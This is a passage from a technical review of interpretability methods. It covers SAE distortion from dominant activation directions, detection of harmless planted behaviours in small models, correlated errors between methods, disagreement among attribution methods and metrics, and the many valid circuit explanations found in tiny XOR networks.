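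A dominant direction can make an SAE look far more accurate than it is. Suppose that direction holds 99% of the variation, and an SAE rebuilds it perfectly but misses 30% of everything else. The SAE misses only 0.3% of the total, so it appears 99.7% accurate. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

The fault also affects which features seem important. Many SAEs use TopK, which limits how many features can be active but not how strongly they activate. Suppose the dominant signal is (10, 0). One feature pointing along (1, 0) can rebuild it with strength 10. Two features pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) can also rebuild it with strength 6.25 each, because their second coordinates cancel. Other pairs work equally well, so each training run can learn a different pair.

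Removing one feature of the pair leaves (5, −3.75). The model receives an unwanted −3.75 in the second coordinate, and the resulting damage makes the removed feature look important. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of the top features that lies outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage in the four models they tested. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

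This explanation predicts that a penalty on total strength should help, since the single feature needs a strength of 10 and the pair needs 12.5. Adding the penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. Whether an SAE has the fault therefore depends on its training objective and on the model:

| Top 50 features with a match in another run | TopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with a penalty on strength |
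|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5% | 76% | 79% | 97% |

Top features in the two Gemma 2 models recurred more often than average under every objective, so the fault is unlikely to explain the poor results for SAEs on Gemma 2 in *MIB* or in DeepMind's tests. Among public SAEs, the original Gemma Scope had almost no distortion in its accuracy scores, but Gemma Scope 2 missed about twice as much outside the dominant direction as its overall score suggested.

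To fix the problem, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output afterwards. They then repeated the analysis on crosscoders, using four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. For each pair, one encoder took both sets of activations as input and one decoder reconstructed both. They trained every version from three random starting points and counted how many of the 50 most important features had a match in another run. As a control, they removed a random direction instead of the dominant one.

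| Pair of activations | Standard crosscoder | Random direction removed | Dominant direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of layer 12 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 91.3% |
| The same, with the dominant direction doubled in one copy | 3.7% | 1.3% | 83.0% |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 93.0% |
| Layer 12 partway through training and at the end | 2.7% | 1.3% | 93.0% |

Both the fault and the repair carried over. Removing any direction slightly changes the crosscoder's task, so the control removed a random one, which didn't help. Removing the dominant direction also reduced the error outside that direction by 21–31%. These results come from one model, but they are much stronger evidence for transfer than the resemblance between the two methods is.

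The crosscoder result only partly matches the SAE result. An SAE feature was "important" if removing it damaged the model's predictions, while a crosscoder feature was "important" if removing it made the reconstruction worse. The crosscoder experiment therefore doesn't show that these features mislead people about the model's behaviour. Researchers also use crosscoders to find features that only one of two models has. The TopK crosscoders found no such features, so the experiment couldn't show whether massive activations create false ones.

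Delisle and Tan didn't test transcoders. The first step would be to measure whether one direction dominates the MLP output that a transcoder predicts. If none does, the criticism's main premise is false for transcoders.

### One behaviour, planted in seven ways

Most of these benchmarks use behaviour that a model learned in ordinary training, so nobody knows exactly what an interpretability method should find. Researchers can instead plant a behaviour in a model and check whether the method reveals it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tests how much the result depends on how they plant it.

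The benchmark uses 61 models trained from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Some were trained to treat false claims about baking cakes as true, some to favour Italian food, and some to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. Each behaviour was trained using seven methods. Six trained a finished model further on example conversations, documents about the behaviour, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated data. The seventh included the behaviour in the model's original training on pairs of answers, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise by accident.

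A behaviour that appears more often is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until versions of a model showed the behaviour about equally often. They then applied four techniques. *Activation oracles* are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The *logit lens* and *Jacobian lens* translate activations into words the model might be about to produce. The fourth technique steers a model along the average difference between its activations and those of the original model, which can exaggerate the planted behaviour enough for someone to notice it.

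The training method strongly affected how easily the techniques revealed a behaviour, but the ranking of the seven methods usually changed between behaviours and between OLMo and Gemma. Only the method built into the original training was fairly consistent, often producing the models that were hardest to interpret. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed the results very little, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain the inconsistency.

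Earlier work by Julian Minder and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data reliably made planted behaviours harder to detect. In eight comparisons on OLMo, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in such data substantially lowered the activation oracles' accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in the other four. Testing only one behaviour could therefore have led to any of these three conclusions.

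Copying a behaviour into a new model had a more consistent effect. The researchers trained models of one type on answers from models of the other type that already had the behaviour. Activation oracles identified the behaviour in these copies 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. A technique that does well on standard planted behaviours may therefore do much worse when a model learns the same behaviour another way.

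These results rank training methods, not interpretability techniques, whose scores use different scales. But they limit what we can conclude about a family of methods from a single test bed. If activation oracles fail on one set of planted behaviours, the cause may be how the models with those behaviours were trained, and a related method might fail there for the same reason without sharing any flaw with activation oracles. Szablewski and colleagues also tried SAEs, but got little valid signal and left them out of the main results. The study used two small models and three harmless behaviours, so this is weak evidence about SAEs on larger models.

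## Agreement and disagreement between methods

Researchers usually don't know what an interpretability method ought to find unless they planted the behaviour themselves, so they often run several methods and check whether the results agree. If a probe, a patching experiment and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) all identify the same part of a network, the finding seems more reliable than if only one of them did. The agreement is weaker evidence if the methods could all have gone wrong for the same reason.

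### Why independence matters

Wimsatt (1981) called this kind of reasoning *robustness analysis* in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. Scientists look for results that stay the same across several independent ways of measuring or deriving them, then work out where the results stop agreeing and why. If three independent arguments for a conclusion each have a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.1³, or 0.001.

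That calculation is wrong if the arguments tend to fail together. Wimsatt gives an example from evolutionary biology. Nearly all of twelve mathematical models implied that selection between groups, as opposed to individuals, should rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then found that it had strong effects in flour beetles. He went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five.

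Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent than when they always err together. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that a network uses some direction, and each method gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. One positive result raises the probability that the network uses the direction to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 0.73. A positive result from a second method raises it to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.09), or about 0.88, if the two methods' errors are independent. If the methods always err together, the probability stays at about 0.73.

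Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose that in 20% of the cases where the network doesn't use the direction, a shared fault makes every method report that it does. In the remaining cases, each method has a 12.5% chance of a false alarm, independent of the other methods, so its overall false alarm rate is still 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

| Methods that all report the finding | Independent errors | Partly shared false alarms | Errors always shared |
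|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.73 |

When ten methods partly share their false alarms, unanimous agreement makes a finding *less* likely to be real. Each method misses a real finding 20% of the time, so all ten detect it only about 11% of the time, while the shared fault makes all ten report a false finding 20% of the time. This result assumes that the methods miss real findings independently, and it does not hold if they always miss the same ones.

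Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that using different instruments or theories isn't enough to make evidence independent in the required sense. In their example, half the suspects in a murder case come from La Jolla. Blond hair and type A blood are each found in 60% of the La Jolla suspects and 40% of the others, so either trait alone makes it more likely that the murderer is from La Jolla. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others. If the murderer has both, the probability that he or she is from La Jolla falls to one third, even though the hair and blood tests are unrelated.

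A shared weakness also doesn't show that a conclusion is false. In 1944, Oswald Avery and colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA could transform one type of bacteria into another. Critics pointed out that all six relied on the same method of purifying the sample, which might have left some protein in it. The conclusion was right, though Stegenga and Menon agree that the evidence was less independent than it looked. They add that methods can safely share an assumption if it is very well established.

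It's hard to know whether errors are independent. Stegenga and Menon doubt that experimenters can usually check this. Harris (2021) argues in *The epistemic value of independent lies* that a well-known defence of agreement between scientific models relies on an unfeasible kind of independence.

### Interpretability methods that can fail together

Some agreement between interpretability methods is guaranteed. For example, gradient-times-input and ε-LRP give identical scores on a ReLU network, so running both is no better than running one.

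Methods with the same training objective can agree because of that objective. If two SAEs with different random initializations learn the same direction, the direction probably isn't an accident of one training run. But both SAEs were trained on the same kind of reconstruction, so their agreement is much stronger evidence that the direction is a stable solution to that objective than that it plays a part in the model's computation.

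Linear probes, SAEs and distributed alignment search (DAS) with a rotation all assume linearity, which mostly causes them to miss the same variables. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, all three may fail to detect it, so three negative results would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. The assumption matters less when all three detect the variable, although they could still share a different fault.

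Researchers may also find directions in different ways and then test them all by patching. Directions from a probe, a difference in means and DAS could all pass this test because patching activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Their shared success is therefore not independent evidence that the network normally uses these directions.

Two very different tests can both give the wrong result for the same feature. The parasite feature that linked a subject's gender to the verb would pass both a probing test for gender and a patching test. DAS can succeed here only by finding a direction that predicts gender and also changes the verb when patched, so it is no coincidence that the feature would pass both tests.

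Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when the second method had no part in choosing the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda, for example, found that their DAS direction in GPT-2's residual stream closely matched one they had calculated without DAS. An error peculiar to DAS would be unlikely to produce such a match.

Researchers could also measure how often two methods fail together by running both on networks where there is nothing to find. Suppose each method raises a false alarm on 30 out of 100 such networks. If the errors are independent, both should be wrong on about nine. If both are wrong on 25, and the other numbers in the example are unchanged, a finding that both methods report has a probability of about 0.72 of being real, no better than a finding from one method alone.

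### What disagreement between attribution methods means

Disagreement can be informative too. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that in scientific modelling, finding that a result is fragile is sometimes worth more than confirming it. In interpretability, people often don't know what to do with such a finding.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used feature attribution at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they often got conflicting results. The interviewees mostly cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

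The researchers then compared six attribution methods on tabular data, text and images. On COMPAS, a dataset with seven features describing criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient-times-input agreed closely with integrated gradients. But each of these methods disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair.

The two pairs of methods estimate different quantities, so they can rank features differently without either being wrong, as the plain gradient and gradient-times-input did for the two investments. Agreement within each pair is weak evidence for the scores, because the methods in a pair have such similar formulas.

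Apparent disagreement also depends on how we measure it. One measure Krishna and colleagues used is the share of top features that two methods have in common. On COMPAS, they compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average about 0.71. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, but only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

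In a separate survey, 14 people said they had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with a personal rule, such as using a favourite method. Five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore refers to 12 people. When participants had to choose between conflicting explanations, about a third of the reasons they gave were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing this way is risky because it tends to reject the explanations that could have shown the intuition was wrong.

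*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests controlling the amount of disagreement when training the model. This might make the model easier to explain, but once training has rewarded agreement, the agreement is no longer independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### When the scores disagree as well

One way to settle a disagreement between methods is to score each method and trust the one that scores highest. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) scored 17 methods on 20 metrics, covering 7,560 combinations of methods, metrics, models and datasets. The metrics measured whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, whether it is stable under small changes, and whether it is simple.

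They then tested whether metrics meant to measure the same thing agreed on a method's rank more than random ranks would. For KernelSHAP on images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. For occlusion, gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (which highlights regions using a network's internal image maps), the metrics agreed in only about 27% of cases. Someone who used only one or two metrics could easily have reached the opposite conclusion about these methods.

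The three metrics for simplicity agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues were suspicious of the result. The metrics rated maps with one compact bright area as more complex than maps with a few scattered dots, while most people would see them the other way round. All three metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore whether bright pixels are next to each other. The metrics seem to agree because they share a bad assumption, as the models of group selection do.

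Methods that share an estimand can also rank very differently. KernelSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP, which averages DeepLIFT scores over many baselines, both approximate Shapley values. On images, KernelSHAP's average rank for faithfulness was about 14th out of 17, while DeepLIFT SHAP's was about 5th. LIME has a different estimand but, like KernelSHAP, works by switching regions of the image on and off, and its average rank was about 15th. A criticism of how KernelSHAP performs on images is therefore more likely to apply to LIME than to DeepLIFT SHAP. The gap between the two SHAP methods was smaller on 3D point clouds, where their average ranks were 7.0 and 8.2 out of 14.

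*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) studies the settings within one common kind of evaluation, which compares an attribution map with a part of the image that an expert has marked, such as a tumour. Researchers have to decide whether the mark is a region, an outline, a box or a point. They also have to choose between a *soft* score, which uses the strength of every pixel, and a *hard* score, which keeps only the strongest pixels and usually counts them equally.

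Suppose a map has one pixel of strength 10 inside the marked region and nine pixels of strength 1 outside it. We want to know how much of the map falls inside.

| Scoring | Share inside the region |
|---|---|
| Soft | 10/19 = 53% |
| Hard, keeping all ten pixels | 1/10 = 10% |
| Hard, keeping only the strongest pixel | 1/1 = 100% |

A reader could judge the same attribution map excellent or terrible depending on whether it is given a soft or a hard score. Karagoz and colleagues compared four attribution methods on four datasets and recorded which kind of mark each method matched best. Switching from soft to hard scores changed the best match for one method on each of two datasets, two methods on the third, and three methods on the fourth, a set of chest scans. On the chest scans, the soft and hard rankings had a correlation of −0.17, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

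These figures show that two evaluations may disagree because of the scoring rather than the attribution methods, but with only four methods, they are too coarse to show how often a published ranking would change. Evaluations can also agree because of the scoring. Two of the metrics in the study always add up to 1, so Karagoz and colleagues left one of them out of the rankings to avoid counting the same result twice. They also caution that a good match with an expert's mark doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, since the model may have used something the expert would ignore.

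### Many explanations of one small network

So far, we have assumed that the methods have one right explanation to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

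They searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every part of the network, or circuit, by itself and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate such as "and" or "or", so that the labels fitted the activations at every step. In the algorithm-first search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's variables with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

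| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR perfectly | 85 |
| Valid sets of labels per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Valid sets of labels in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for the two algorithms, without narrower versions of the same match | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test couldn't identify which one the network used.

A simpler network helps explain how one circuit can have so many labels. It has two neurons, P = ReLU(A + B) and Q = ReLU(A + B − 1), and outputs P − 2Q. We count any value above 0.5 as true.

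| A | B | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

P is true when at least one of A and B is true, and Q is true when both are. We could describe the output as "P and not Q" or as "exactly one of P and Q". The descriptions differ only when Q is true and P is false, which never happens on ordinary inputs, so both match the output on those inputs.

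Some of the 45,543 sets of labels differ in equally minor ways. Méloux and colleagues list 24 sets for one circuit in another XOR network, and the first two differ only on a combination of neuron values that never occurs. Patching can sometimes distinguish such descriptions. If we copy Q from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the output is 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as false. "P and not Q" predicts this, but "exactly one of P and Q" doesn't. The total therefore overstates how many explanations would remain after further tests.

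Patching doesn't always leave a single explanation, though. In the network with the 24 sets of labels, the researchers tested 56 formulas for XOR, and four matched perfectly. The test rejected the other 52, even though they also give the right answers. But the test was quite easy, because two true-or-false inputs allow only 16 pairs of base and source. A wrong algorithm would have to pass many more swaps on a task with more inputs.

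Even so, this result adds to the theorem by Sutter and colleagues, which depends on the freedom to choose any alignment map. Here several algorithms passed by matching groups of neurons directly, without any rotation or learned map.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, possibly because it left fewer spare neurons. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. They couldn't search the earlier layers. None of these experiments used a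 language model.

If two methods find different circuits, neither method is necessarily broken. We can test each circuit by running it by itself. If both reproduce the behaviour, the methods may have found two of many sufficient circuits. If one circuit doesn't, we have a reason to doubt the method that found it.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Perhaps it doesn't matter how many explanations pass if the one we have is useful. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and cite Wu and colleagues, who defended DAS by arguing that its explanations still let researchers predict and control a model. Joshi and colleagues mention other successes that didn't require a unique explanation, such as concepts from a chess-playing AI that helped grandmasters improve.

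We can test the reply on the two descriptions of the simple XOR network:

| Question | "P and not Q" | "Exactly one of P and Q" | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it compute on ordinary inputs? | XOR | XOR | XOR |
| What does it compute if we switch Q off? | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| What is the output for (0, 0) if we switch Q on? | false | true | false |

We can use either description to find out what the network computes or what happens without Q, but we need the right one to know what happens when Q is switched on. So more than one explanation can be acceptable, as long as every explanation that passes our tests gives the same answer to the question we are asking. This is close to what Joshi and colleagues mean by an *identifiable* quantity, which has the same value under all the hypotheses that the evidence can't separate.

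The reply is weakest when someone wants to remove a behaviour. Each of the 85 circuits can compute XOR by itself, so a researcher could find one, describe it correctly and use it to predict the network's answers. But disabling the parts found only in that circuit might leave another one working. To learn whether the behaviour is gone, the researcher has to test the network with those parts disabled.

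Choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't solve this, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an explanation just because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They see more promise in requiring explanations to pass several kinds of test. This helps only if the tests reject different wrong explanations. For example, in the simple XOR network, patching rejects a description that fits all four ordinary inputs, while checking those inputs again would reject nothing new.
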